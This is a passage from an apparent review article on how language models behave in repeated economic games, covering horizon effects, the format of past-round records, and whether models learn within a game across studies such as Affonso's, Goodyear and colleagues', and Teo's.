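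The models produced nearly 32,000 written reasons. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models label a tenth of them. Where the two agreed, Gemini referred to the horizon in about 95 per cent of cases and OpenAI's models in about 76 per cent. In one reason, from the tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending, Gemini wrote that it expected the match to last four rounds, and it cooperated to build trust. The correct expectation was 1.33 rounds. Four would be correct if 75 per cent were the chance of continuing, and cooperation would then have been sustainable. Payne and Alloui-Cros infer that the written reasoning helps to produce the move. A single case can't prove that, but Gemini's unusual choice to cooperate is consistent with its mistaken estimate.

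GPT-4o mini made a different kind of error. In one explanation from the same tournament, it correctly cited the 75 per cent chance that the game would end, but cooperated anyway because this might foster trust if the game went on. The low chance of continuing was a reason not to cooperate.

A higher chance of another round usually means more rounds, so the effects of the two are easily confused. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) separated them by copying Pedro Dal Bó's 2005 experiment with human players. Some matches had a fixed length of one, two or four rounds. Others had a continuation chance of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which gives the same lengths on average. The payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10, which put the threshold for the continuation chance at about 0.54. The study tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, and the table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

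| | One round | Two rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, known length | 10.3 | 10.1 | 21.4 |
| People, uncertain length with the same average | 9.2 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| Models, known length | 16.2 | 21.4 | 24.0 |
| Models, uncertain length with the same average | 33.3 | 38.4 | 37.8 |

People cooperated more as the chance of another round rose, while the models' cooperation hardly changed. The most revealing results are in the first column, where the chance of continuing is 0. Such a game has only one round, and people treated it that way, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt expressed the length as a probability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 37.5 per cent of its choices in the one-round game and in all of them when the continuation chance was 0. Zheng and colleagues conclude that mentioning a future affected the models' cooperation, but the likelihood of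 that future had little effect. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a similar result for a Qwen 2.5 model, which cooperated more under an open horizon but did not carry out backward induction.

The models differed widely from these averages. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated in at most 9 per cent of their choices under any condition. Constant defection is an equilibrium whatever the chance of another round, so this isn't an error, but it doesn't show whether they took future rounds into account. The one-round figures for each model are based on only 32 choices.

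### Retaliation and turn-taking

Akata and colleagues posted the first version of their study in 2023 and published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. It covers GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which have long been superseded, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. Its follow-up experiments are still a good example of how to find the cause of a pattern of play.

The best-known result comes from the match described earlier, in which GPT-4 defected nine times after a program defected once. The pattern held when the labels, the order of the options or the unit of payment changed. Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 in advance what the program would do, and GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. In another version, they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, and it started cooperating again in round 3.

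GPT-4's behaviour could be called unforgiving, but it may also have kept defecting because that earned more points. The program cooperated however GPT-4 treated it, so each defection earned GPT-4 10 points, while cooperating would have earned 8. Over nine rounds, GPT-4 made 90 points instead of 72. Because the opponent never retaliated, a researcher cannot distinguish unforgiving behaviour from a correct judgement that the opponent was harmless. A version in which the program retaliated against GPT-4's defections would have separated the two explanations.

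In the Battle of the Sexes, the failure is clearer because GPT-4 lost points by it. When the game is repeated, players can take turns getting their preferred option, and people often do. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated, starting with the option GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite. That strategy matches the program in five rounds out of ten and earns 50 points, while following the alternation would have earned 85.

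GPT-4 recognised the program's alternating pattern but did not act on it. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards as a player, and from round 3 as an observer of someone else's match. When they asked it to state its prediction before each choice, it began to alternate in round 6. The experimenters allowed GPT-4 only a one-token answer, so it could not reason in writing without the extra question. Current reasoning models do so by default, which makes this gap between predicting and acting less likely to recur in the same form.

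### The last round

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a known last round is the clearest benchmark because defecting there gives a higher payoff against any opponent. Affonso's study of 25 models has the largest set of such rounds, taken from a battery of 38 games. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, themselves and a set of fixed programs, with five runs for each combination. The nine strongest models played only the fixed programs. The last-round analysis pools the games that Affonso classes as cooperation games and that had ten announced rounds, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

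The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices for some of the models.

| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
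| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Averages over all ten rounds would hide most of this. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperated at similar rates overall, 56 and 54 per cent, and both almost stopped in round 10. The three Claude models at the top still cooperated in that round in more than half of their matches. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted such differences better than its size or generation did. All these models now have successors.

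Gemini 3 Pro's play is a strong response to many of the programs it met. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, nothing earns more than nine rounds of cooperation followed by one defection. Affonso compares this pattern to the reputation-building that Kreps and his co-authors described, and reports that the Gemini 3 models' explanations refer to trust and reputation until round 9 and then to defection. Gemini 3 Pro took the first step of backward induction but not the second, which would have meant defecting in round 9 as well. Either its reasoning stopped there, or it correctly expected its opponents not to reason that far.

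In these games, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after an opponent defected. The same rates in round 10 would produce the observed 57 per cent cooperation if about 59 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. Opus 4.6 may therefore have played its usual version of tit-for-tat in the last round, as if the match were going to continue, rather than being undecided.

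The prediction of zero cooperation also does not apply to every pooled game. In the commons dilemma, players harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take too much, so restraint can be the best response even in the last round. The sample is also small, and the 56.9 per cent for Opus 4.6 represents 41 of 72 matches. But neither point explains why Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round of the same games.

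### Preference or failure of reasoning

Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, and points out that their explanations refer to fairness and mutual benefit even in round 10. He concedes that his design cannot rule out that the models do not apply backward induction to such decisions. A model that cooperates in round 10 has misread the game if it is trying to protect future rounds, but not if it knowingly gives up two points to treat its partner fairly.

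The model's written explanations cannot show why it cooperates in the last round, since a model that has overlooked the end of the game may also write about fairness. It would help more to ask the model, before its last choice, which move earns more points now and whether the opponent will have a chance to respond, much as Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a prediction. If the model answers both questions correctly and still cooperates, overlooking the end of the game is no longer a plausible reason. Asking may change the choice, as it did for GPT-4, so some runs must omit the questions.

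Instructions offer another way to tell the explanations apart. If a model knows that defection pays more and cooperates out of preference, explicitly telling it to maximise its own points should reduce last-round cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appears in two of the studies, may show this effect. Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its points, and it almost always defected in one-shot games. In Affonso's experiment, where the printed rules set no such goal, it cooperated in 32 per cent of last rounds. But Affonso's last rounds also followed a history of play, which the one-shot games lacked, so the instruction is only one possible cause of the difference. Under the same kind of instruction, GPT-4o mini kept cooperating in Payne and Alloui-Cros's shortest matches, which looks more like poor reasoning than a considered preference.

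The payoffs can help show whether a model cooperates in the last round out of concern for fairness or out of habit, without asking it extra questions. Someone who cares about fairness will usually give up a few points for it more readily than many. In Affonso's four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1, 2, 3 or 4 points by defecting against a cooperator in the last round. If a model cooperates less in round 10 as this gain rises, while its earlier play stays much the same, it is probably weighing the points it gives up. If its round-10 cooperation stays the same, that would suggest a fixed habit, although a very strong preference for fairness would produce the same result. Affonso's published last-round figures pool the four versions, but the dataset is public, so other researchers could compare them.

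Researchers could also compare the last round with a one-shot game that has the same payoffs and instructions. A model that cooperates in both may have a general preference for cooperation. If it cooperates only in the last round, it may be returning a favour to a partner who has cooperated so far, or it may have lost track of how many rounds remain. To tell these apart, researchers could give the model an invented history of play and state plainly that no further round will follow. A model that is returning a favour should still cooperate after reading this, while one that had lost track should stop cooperating.

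*SODE* (2026), a framework for studying groups of model players, proposes a test over many matches. When people play one finite game after another, their first defection tends to come earlier as they learn that cooperation breaks down near the end. The test records the round of the first defection and checks whether it also comes earlier with experience, which would suggest learned backward induction. Between matches, however, the models receive only total counts of past cooperation and defection, not the rounds in which they occurred. A model could therefore fail to defect earlier because it had no record of when its earlier partners defected, and an earlier first defection could be a reaction to a rising count of defections.

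## How past rounds are shown to the model

*SODE* gives the model running totals. For the same game, another researcher could list every round, show only the last five, or let the model keep its own notes. In some experiments, this choice determines whether the model's play looks rational.

### Payoff-only and full-information feedback

Suppose two sellers, A and B, offer the same product, which costs each of them 1 euro to make. They set whole-euro prices at the same time. Ten customers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, five buy from each. A charges 6 euros and sells nothing.

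With payoff-only feedback, which learning theorists call bandit feedback, a player finds out only what its own choice earned. A sees a profit of 0 and can infer that B charged less than 6, but not how much less. A price of 4 might have earned 30 euros or nothing. With full-information feedback, the player learns, or can calculate, what every available choice would have earned. If A also sees that B charged 5, A can fill in the whole row:

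| A's price | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's profit | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

A's regret, the points missed by not choosing the best response, is 30 in this round. In the notation used earlier, regret in round $t$ is

$$\max_a u(a,b_t)-u(a_t,b_t).$$

Learning theorists often use "regret" to mean something else, the difference between the player's total and what the best single choice would have earned if repeated in every round. If B charges 5 in one round and 3 in the next while A charges 6 in both, A's round-by-round regrets add up to 40, but no fixed price would have earned A more than 30.

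B's price is useful to A only because A knows how customers behave. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) includes the demand formula in the prompt of its pricing game, so a model that sees both prices has full information. The two-seller test in *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) also reports the rival's price, along with the model's own sales and profit, but leaves out the formula, so the model has to work out from experience how sales respond to prices.

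### Eight records of one traffic game

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, kept the game fixed and changed only the record of past rounds. Eighteen copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model with much stronger successors, each chose a route to the same destination in each of 40 rounds. Game A had two routes, and a driver on either one lost 210 points plus 10 for every driver on that route. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and each driver loses 300 points.

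Game B adds a free link that joins the congested halves of the two routes. A driver who takes it replaces the fixed charge of 210 with a congestion charge of at most 180, so taking the link is the best choice whatever the others do. In equilibrium all 18 drivers take it and pay 360 each, more than they paid without it, an outcome known as Braess's paradox.

The record varied in three ways. It showed either the driver's own choices alone or those choices and the number of drivers on each route. It gave either payoffs or regrets. It was either the full conversation so far, including the model's earlier reasoning, or a compact list of results. Goodyear and colleagues call the list a summary, although it covers every round. The table gives the average number of drivers who took the link in Game B.

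| What the record shows | Full conversation | Compact list |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, own choices only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regrets, everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regrets, own choices only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Shortening the record, replacing payoffs with regrets, and hiding the other drivers' choices each brought play closer to equilibrium, regardless of the other two settings. In Game B, the best route is a dominant strategy, so a driver can find it from the rules without any history. With the least helpful record, GPT-4o still failed to choose it about three-quarters of the time.

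In Game A, the averages are close to nine drivers per route in most formats, but the numbers swung widely between rounds. With the full conversation, the emptier route carried about 15 per cent of the drivers in an average round, compared with about 40 per cent with the compact list. Many drivers apparently saw a jam, moved to the other route together and caused a new jam there. They switched less often with the compact list and when they saw only their own choices.

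Drivers in Game A could work out how many drivers took each route from their own payoffs, even when the record left out the others. Each driver started a round with 400 points, so one who finished with 60 had lost 340 and must have shared the route with 12 others. That leaves five on the other route, where the driver would have lost 270. Adding the route counts to the record therefore only makes explicit what the model could already derive. Results from two standard learning algorithms also suggest that the amount of information was not the main issue. In Game B, 13.8 drivers used the link under EXP3, which receives only payoff feedback, and 13.9 used it under Multiplicative Weights Update, which receives full information.

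Playing closer to equilibrium did not bring higher payoffs in Game B, where drivers would all do better if they all stayed off the link. A low number in the table could in principle reflect cooperation. The sample explanations suggest otherwise, since they are mostly about congestion and which route will be empty next, but they come from one driver in the last round of one run per format.

The full conversation and the list also differ in length, in layout and in whether the model rereads its own earlier reasoning. Goodyear and colleagues noticed that models given the full conversation often reacted only to the latest round, but they did not test which of these differences caused this.

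The best way to show past rounds depends on whether the researcher wants the model to play near equilibrium or like people. GPT-4o comes closest to equilibrium when it sees a compact list of regrets, and closest to people when it sees a list of payoffs and only its own choices. In the 2009 experiment with people that the study copied, an average of 14.8 of 18 participants took the link. Those participants, however, had been told the number of drivers on every route, information that GPT-4o's list of payoffs and choices left out.

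Hiding the other players' choices does not always make play steadier. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro choose production quantities in a market where the total determines the price. The models learned to cooperate when they saw each player's quantity, but played somewhat erratically when they saw only the total. Because a player can calculate its own payoff from the total, Yao and colleagues conclude that the models are not entirely rational. That conclusion goes too far, because with more than two players, they cannot tell from the total who broke an agreement or whether anyone else is limiting production, and a player trying to cooperate has good reason to want that information. The two conditions also differed in another respect, since the models that saw only the total were not told how many opponents they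 had.

### Layout and length

The layout of the record seems to matter less in a short game between two players. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presented the history of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics, and ran each version 30 times in self-play. The largest difference in cooperation between any two versions was 6.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2. The largest differences for Gemini 2.5 Flash (13.8 points), Claude Haiku 4.5 (2.7) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (1.0) could be chance. By comparison, changing how the prompt described the player's character moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75.2 points.

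These results don't contradict the traffic study. A record of ten rounds between two players is easy to read in any layout, and the models were newer. The figure for Gemini is also large enough that 30 runs may have been too few to detect a real effect.

Showing a model only a window of recent rounds leaves out information about earlier play. A model that sees only the last two rounds may see that both players defected, but not who defected first or how long they had cooperated before. *The Memory Curse* varied the window from 0 to 80 rounds for seven open models, each playing four social dilemmas against copies of itself for up to 500 rounds. Cooperation declined with longer windows in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95 per cent or higher in the other ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1 per cent of its choices when it saw two rounds,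 but in only 20.6 per cent when it saw 80. A researcher who tested only one of these windows would have called the model either highly cooperative or hostile, depending on the window.

A longer window also makes the prompt longer, which could affect the model regardless of what the extra rounds contain. *The Memory Curse* therefore includes a version that replaces the real rounds with invented cooperative ones while keeping the prompt the same length. Cooperation recovered substantially, so length alone does not explain the decline. *mini-psych-agent* (2026), which gives models several kinds of memory in psychological tasks, has the same problem because most of its memory settings differ in both prompt length and content. Its comparison between a recent window and a search for relevant past rounds is more informative because the two have equal prompt budgets.

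When a model has several opponents, "the last five rounds" can mean the last five rounds of the whole game or the last five meetings with the current opponent. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) uses the latter, lists the newest meeting first and keeps the record even if the opponent moves out of range for a while. This record lets a model recognise an old partner, which a general window of the same length might not.

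### Records from another game

The history can come from a different match. Luo and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini one of four records before a pricing game against another version of the model. The record was either empty or contained earlier rounds against a copy of the model, tit-for-tat, or a program that had learned to keep prices high and was hard to exploit. They combined these records with three prompts: one without strategic advice, one that asked for a strategy that stays profitable against a rival's best response, and one that suggested predicting the rival's strategy and responding to it.

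They then matched six of the twelve combinations against one another for 50 rounds, with four possible prices. The scores below are average profits against all six, on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 100 is what two sellers would earn by acting as a monopoly.

| Advice in the prompt | Earlier rounds against | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 10.8 |
| None | High-price program | 25.6 |
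| Withstand a best response | Copy of the model | 10.8 |
| Withstand a best response | High-price program | 15.1 |
| Predict and respond | Copy of the model | 14.5 |
| Predict and respond | Tit-for-tat | 36.8 |

Within each pair of rows, the model and the advice are the same, so the difference in scores comes from the record or from chance. The difference is clear in the first and third pairs, but in the second the 95 per cent intervals overlap. The scores probably overstate the typical effect of a record, because Luo and colleagues chose these six combinations to cover a range from competitive to collusive play.

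It is also unclear how the record of earlier rounds worked. The prompt template printed by Luo and colleagues has no line about the change of opponent. GPT-5 mini may have picked up a general habit from the earlier rounds, or taken them as evidence about its new opponent. Adding a sentence that announces the new opponent would help separate these explanations.

### Notes and tools

In the experiments above, the prompt already contains the history when the model chooses. Fish and colleagues instead let the model fetch it. Each period starts with a fresh chat and a set of tools, functions the model can call by name. In the pricing tasks, one tool returns all past prices, quantities and profits, another returns the notes the model wrote in a period it specifies, and a third saves new notes. Setting a price ends the period and clears the chat.

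The data tool's description instructs the model to always read past results before setting a price, but the tool's definition does not enforce this. Two models with access to the same history may therefore base their choices on different parts of it. If a model repeats a bad price, the researcher has to check the tool-call log to find out whether the model misjudged the data or never retrieved them.

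A model's notes add its own conclusions to the record, including mistaken ones. In a purchasing task from the same benchmark, o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, had 100 attempts to find the best plan within a budget. After seven attempts, it noted that further exploration did not seem worthwhile and went back to an earlier plan. That run scored 18 out of 100. The model could still look up the raw results through a tool, but its note gave it a reason not to explore in later attempts.

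Studies also handle notes differently. Luo and colleagues' prompt contains the last 100 rounds and two files, one for plans and one for insights. Whatever the model writes replaces the old contents, so it has to copy an insight again every round to keep it. *EconEvals* keeps old notes, but the model has to request them by period.

### What a paper must disclose

How often GPT-4o takes the link in Game B depends on the record of past rounds it is shown, with the share of drivers taking it ranging from about a quarter to nearly all. A repeated test therefore measures the model together with the record, and a score reported without the record is incomplete.

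The most useful thing a paper can print is one complete prompt from late in a match. A first-round prompt shows the rules but not the history, and a phrase such as "the model sees past rounds" fits almost every format described here. A late prompt shows the layout, the order of the rounds, whose choices and payoffs appear, and whether the model's earlier reasoning is still there. It also shows whether the rules contain enough information to turn a rival's price into full-information feedback. Some details still need stating separately:

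- the length of the window, and whether it counts all rounds or only those with the current opponent;
- the source of any rounds that the model did not play in this match;
- the instructions for writing notes, and whether new notes replace old ones;
- the definitions of any tools, with a log of the calls that the model made.

Ye and colleagues propose a standard audit card for simulations, meant to match a paper's claims to the robustness checks behind them. For a repeated game, the most relevant check is to repeat the main comparison with a second reasonable record of past rounds. If model X cooperates more than model Y when shown a ten-round list but less when shown the full conversation, the results do not show a general difference between the models.

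A paper should also report the exact model version and the dates of the runs. Luo and colleagues used a prompt much like that of a 2024 pricing experiment in which the models had colluded. Without added history or advice, their own model did not collude from most starting prices. They could not rerun the original experiment because its models were no longer available.

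## Whether models learn from feedback during a game

A model can have all the past rounds in its prompt and still not learn from them. To learn, it has to read the earlier choices correctly, predict what the other players will do next, and choose the action with the highest payoff if that prediction is right. A failure at any of these steps can lead to a bad choice, but a model can also choose well without completing them all. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a model that ignores the record and always defects gives a best response in every round.

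### Reading, believing and acting

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, by Jan Sobotka, Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu, tests the steps separately. In the main experiments, three open models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) played games with two actions and random payoffs. The opponent chose action A with a fixed probability, regardless of earlier rounds. A program randomly generated a history of up to 30 rounds, including the choices that the prompt attributed to the model, so poor early play by the model could not affect the evidence it received.

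Sobotka and colleagues tested how models read the game's history by using probes, which are simple formulas trained to predict some fact about the game from the numbers inside the network just before the model answers. In round 15, the opponent's first and most recent choices were the easiest to recover from Llama, and those from the middle rounds were the hardest. Llama may therefore give the middle rounds less weight, although information that is hard for a probe to extract can still affect the answer.

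The researchers measured beliefs in two ways, by asking the model about the opponent and by training probes to predict the same thing. Across three kinds of game, the probes were more accurate than the model's answers in four out of five comparisons. Either the models hold better beliefs than they report, or the probes did some of the calculating themselves. To check this for Llama, the researchers trained an equally simple formula on the raw choices and payoffs. The formula estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did, as expected, since that only takes counting. It did no better than chance at predicting the game's equilibrium, which takes more than counting, while the probe did much better.

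A further test asks whether beliefs move by the right amount. The prompt says that the opponent is one of two types. In the printed example, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. If $o_t$ is the odds that the opponent is of the first type after round $t$, Bayes' rule requires

$$\log o_t-\log o_{t-1}=\log\frac{\pi_1(a_t)}{\pi_2(a_t)},$$

where $\pi_1(a_t)$ and $\pi_2(a_t)$ are the probabilities with which each type makes the choice just seen. Every A multiplies the odds by 0.28/0.63, or 0.44, and every B multiplies them by 1.95. This holds in round 20 just as in round 2.

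Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount in the first rounds but by too little later. By round 10, the correlation between actual and correct updates had fallen below half its initial value, and the other models showed a similar decline. Some of this decline could come from a ceiling on confidence, since a model that never goes above 95 per cent certainty will stop updating once it gets there, even if it still processes each new round accurately.

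The largest losses came at the last step. In about 95 per cent of games, a best response to the model's own internal belief would have earned more than the model did. Llama's play covered only 34 per cent of the distance between random choice and the best possible play. One cause was a bias toward the letter A. When A was the best response, the models often chose it with a probability above 0.9, but they were much less reliable when the best response was B. The bias remained when B was listed first, so it follows the letter rather than the position.

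A model's good response does not always depend on first identifying the opponent's type. In one version, the two types had different payoffs, and the model had to work out how each would play. Identifying the type was harder than when the prompt stated the probabilities, yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94 per cent of the time. It probably reacted directly to the opponent's past choices, so a good response does not show that the model holds the belief the test was designed to detect.

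The prompts for these experiments required a single-letter answer with no written reasoning. Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only the tests that don't require access to a model's internals. The beliefs of GPT-5 and Sonnet, which reasoned before answering, also became less responsive over the rounds, but more slowly. GPT-5.4 mini, which did not reason first, would have gained by playing the best response to its own stated belief in 8.5 per cent of two-action games and 28.1 per cent of three-action games. All three models have stronger successors, so the gap between belief and action may be even smaller today.

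### Opponents that reason at a known level

It is easy to learn how often an opponent plays A when the opponent doesn't respond to the player's moves. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead used programmed opponents that do respond. Psychologists use "mentalization" to mean inferring what others believe and intend.

In the 150-round inspection game, the model or a person plays an employee, and a program plays the employer. The employee does best to work when the employer inspects and to shirk when the employer does not. The program tracks the employee's choices and accounts for how the employee reacts to the employer's choices. In some conditions, the model must first predict the employer's next choice, and the best reply to that prediction becomes the model's move.

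| | Average payoff per round | Rounds worked (%) | Rounds with a changed choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.545 | 33.6 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.533 | 34.3 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 0.556 | 46.6 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek | 0.359 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 0.502 | 39.6 | 39.3 |

Without the prediction step, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked in almost every round, which made them easy for an employer to predict. With it, their payoffs rose sharply, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were significantly worse than chance, although its payoff still rose by more than half. The higher payoffs therefore do not show that the models had begun to read the employer correctly.

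A likelier explanation is that predicting made the models change their choices more often, and an employer that tracks its employee's choices earns less when those choices are hard to predict. Among the eight groups, those that switched more often also earned more. In a game like this, a player can do much better over 150 rounds without forming an accurate belief.

Sohail and colleagues also fitted several models of learning to the choices and compared them with a reference model that does not learn. A model in which the player expects the opponent to react to it best described both GPT-5 and the human participants. For GPT-4.1 without the prediction step, simple reinforcement learning (repeating what has paid off) gave the best fit. In simulation, however, that model worked in 59 per cent of rounds, while GPT-4.1 had worked in 5 per cent, so even the best-fitting model described GPT-4.1's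 behaviour poorly.

Their second game was rock-paper-scissors, with the letters J, Q and Z in place of the usual names. Players faced three programs, which reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2, so a player should reason one level higher than the program. GPT-5 outscored people and DeepSeek against all three. Its score rose by about 0.06 points per round with each level of the program's reasoning, whereas people's scores fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. Judging by the fitted beliefs, GPT-5 mostly played one level above each program, while people and DeepSeek clearly did so only against the simplest.

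No letter in this game is inherently better than another, so GPT-5's lead is hard to explain unless it used the record. The evidence that it reasoned about the program's reasoning is weaker, because a model can beat a rule-following program by spotting a regularity in its choices. The analysis of levels also left out the 45 per cent of rounds in which the fitted model did not clearly favour one level, and players who more often matched the right level did not reliably score higher.

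The comparison with people was also not quite even. Each person played against all three programs in turn and had to notice that something had changed, while each copy of GPT-5 played against only one program for 40 rounds. The researchers then joined separate games into composite participants, so GPT-5 never had to unlearn what had worked in the previous block.

### Contributions that do not fall

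The strongest claim that models do not learn within a game comes from *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft of June 2026 by Po Han Teo, an independent researcher. Its main evidence is a public goods game. Each of four players gets 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A player who contributes $c_i$ ends the round with

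$$20-c_i+0.4\,(c_1+c_2+c_3+c_4).$$

A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 tokens on balance, whatever the others do, but the other three gain 1.2 tokens between them, so the group's total rises by 0.6. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. Keeping everything is the dominant strategy in a single round, and backward induction extends it to all ten rounds when the number is announced in advance. People instead start by contributing about half their tokens and give less as the rounds go by.

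Teo tested one family of open models, Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (0.5B to 32B). He combined each size with five sampling temperatures (which control how random the answers are), two levels of numerical precision, a base and an instruction-tuned version, and three wordings of the game, for a total of 360 combinations. In each combination, 24 groups of four copies of the same model played ten rounds, and the prompt listed every player's past contributions.

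The table gives the average change in contributions per round for each size, and the results of two further tests. The human figures come from earlier experiments with different participants.

| Size | Change per round (tokens) | Response to a stated contribution (slope) | Effect of punishment on last-round contribution (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +0.24 | – | −0.25 |
| 1.5B | +0.13 | 0.12 to 0.23 | −2.20 |
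| 3B | +0.19 | – | −2.32 |
| 7B | +0.13 | 0.25 to 0.34 | −1.97 |
| 14B | +0.16 | – | −2.18 |
| 32B | +0.15 | 0.47 to 0.70 | −0.51 |
| People | −0.91 | 0.5 to 0.7 | about +12 |

Over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by about eight tokens, while the models' rose by one or two. The models' contributions fell in only a few settings, all with the 3B model and a competitive wording, and by at most 0.63 tokens per round.

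The slopes come from a separate test without any history. The model chose its contribution after reading a prompt that stated what the other three players would contribute, from 0 to 20 tokens. A slope of 0.5 means the model gives half a token more for each extra token from the others. So the 32B model responds to other players' contributions about as strongly as people do, but only when the prompt states them outright.

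The last column shows the effect of letting players pay one token to take three from another player. This greatly raises contributions among people, but it slightly lowered them among the models. Being punished in one round had almost no effect on whether a model punished others in the next. The program that read the answers counted unclear ones as no punishment, so the models may have punished more than it recorded.

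Teo also varied what the prompt said about how long the game would last. When it gave an 80 per cent chance of another round instead of a fixed ten rounds, the instruction-tuned 32B model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more, depending on the temperature. When the prompt announced the final round, the same model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one temperature. Teo concludes from all these results that the models are static level-k players, meaning that they recognise the type of game, retrieve a depth of reasoning that training has tied to that type, and keep to it whatever happens.

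### How far the static reading holds

Average contributions can stay flat or rise even when players respond to one another. Suppose each player contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average contribution in the previous round. If all four start at 8 tokens, they give 8.8 in the next round, then 9.3, then 9.6, and they settle at 10. Every player responds to feedback in every round, and the slope of 0.6 is within the human range.

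The fixed part of the rule, 4 tokens, makes the difference. Without it, the same players would give 4.8 tokens, then 2.9, and so on towards zero. Teo reports the slopes but not the fixed parts, so readers can't calculate from the paper where a group of 32B models should end up.

The make-up of the groups matters for the same reason. Contributions decline among people partly because generous players cut back after meeting selfish ones. Four copies of one model differ only by the randomness of sampling, so a generous copy rarely meets a selfish one. A better test would put one model in a group with three programs that contribute 12 tokens for three rounds and nothing after that. It would be fair to call the model static if it kept contributing 12 tokens until the end.

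The level-k label fits this game badly because every level above 0 predicts the dominant choice, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Here that choice is to contribute zero, so a contribution of 8 or 12 tokens doesn't indicate depth of reasoning. Giving nothing also earns the most in that round, so Teo is wrong to call the 32B model's matching of other players' contributions a best response. The slope measures conditional cooperation, which is interesting but different from depth of reasoning.

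His other game was a one-shot beauty contest with p at two-thirds, where level-k does apply. The 32B model picked 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation. This is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, the highest guess that survives two rounds of elimination. It lies between levels 0 and 1 in the level-k scheme, although the model probably took two steps to calculate it.

The lack of defection in the last round is better evidence, but the prompt weakens it. As printed, it describes a ten-round game, lists the results of two rounds, and then calls the current round the final one. A model that noticed the contradiction had some reason to doubt that the round was final. The 32B model may also have contributed out of preference, like the Claude models that cooperated in Affonso's last rounds. Teo prints a prompt that asks the model to predict the others' contributions, but doesn't report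 the results, which would have helped here.

The finding may not apply to newer models, because Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024 and is now several generations old. Affonso found that some newer frontier models do defect in an announced last round, and Teo accepts that larger models may be capable of backward induction. He also concedes that his two games differ in more than repetition. One is a contest of wits with a single winner and the other is a social dilemma, so a contrast between them could come from the type of game rather than from repetition. His data do establish that groups of identical Qwen 2.5 models do not reproduce the human decline under any of 360 settings, which is a useful warning for anyone who wants to replace human subjects with such groups.

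### Beauty contests with several rounds

Repeating the beauty contest removes the second difference, since the same game can be played with and without feedback. Siting Estee Lu did this in the Economics and Business Review (2025), using data from an earlier experiment with nine models, among them Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4. The game lasted six periods, and the prompt included results from up to three past periods, listing everyone's number, the average, two-thirds of the average and the winner.

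Most of the models moved towards the equilibrium of 0 over the periods, as people do. Lu measured the speed as the share by which a player's number falls from one period to the next,

$$c_t=\frac{a_t-a_{t+1}}{a_t},$$

where $a_t$ is the number chosen in period $t$. A model that goes from 30 to 20 has a rate of one-third.

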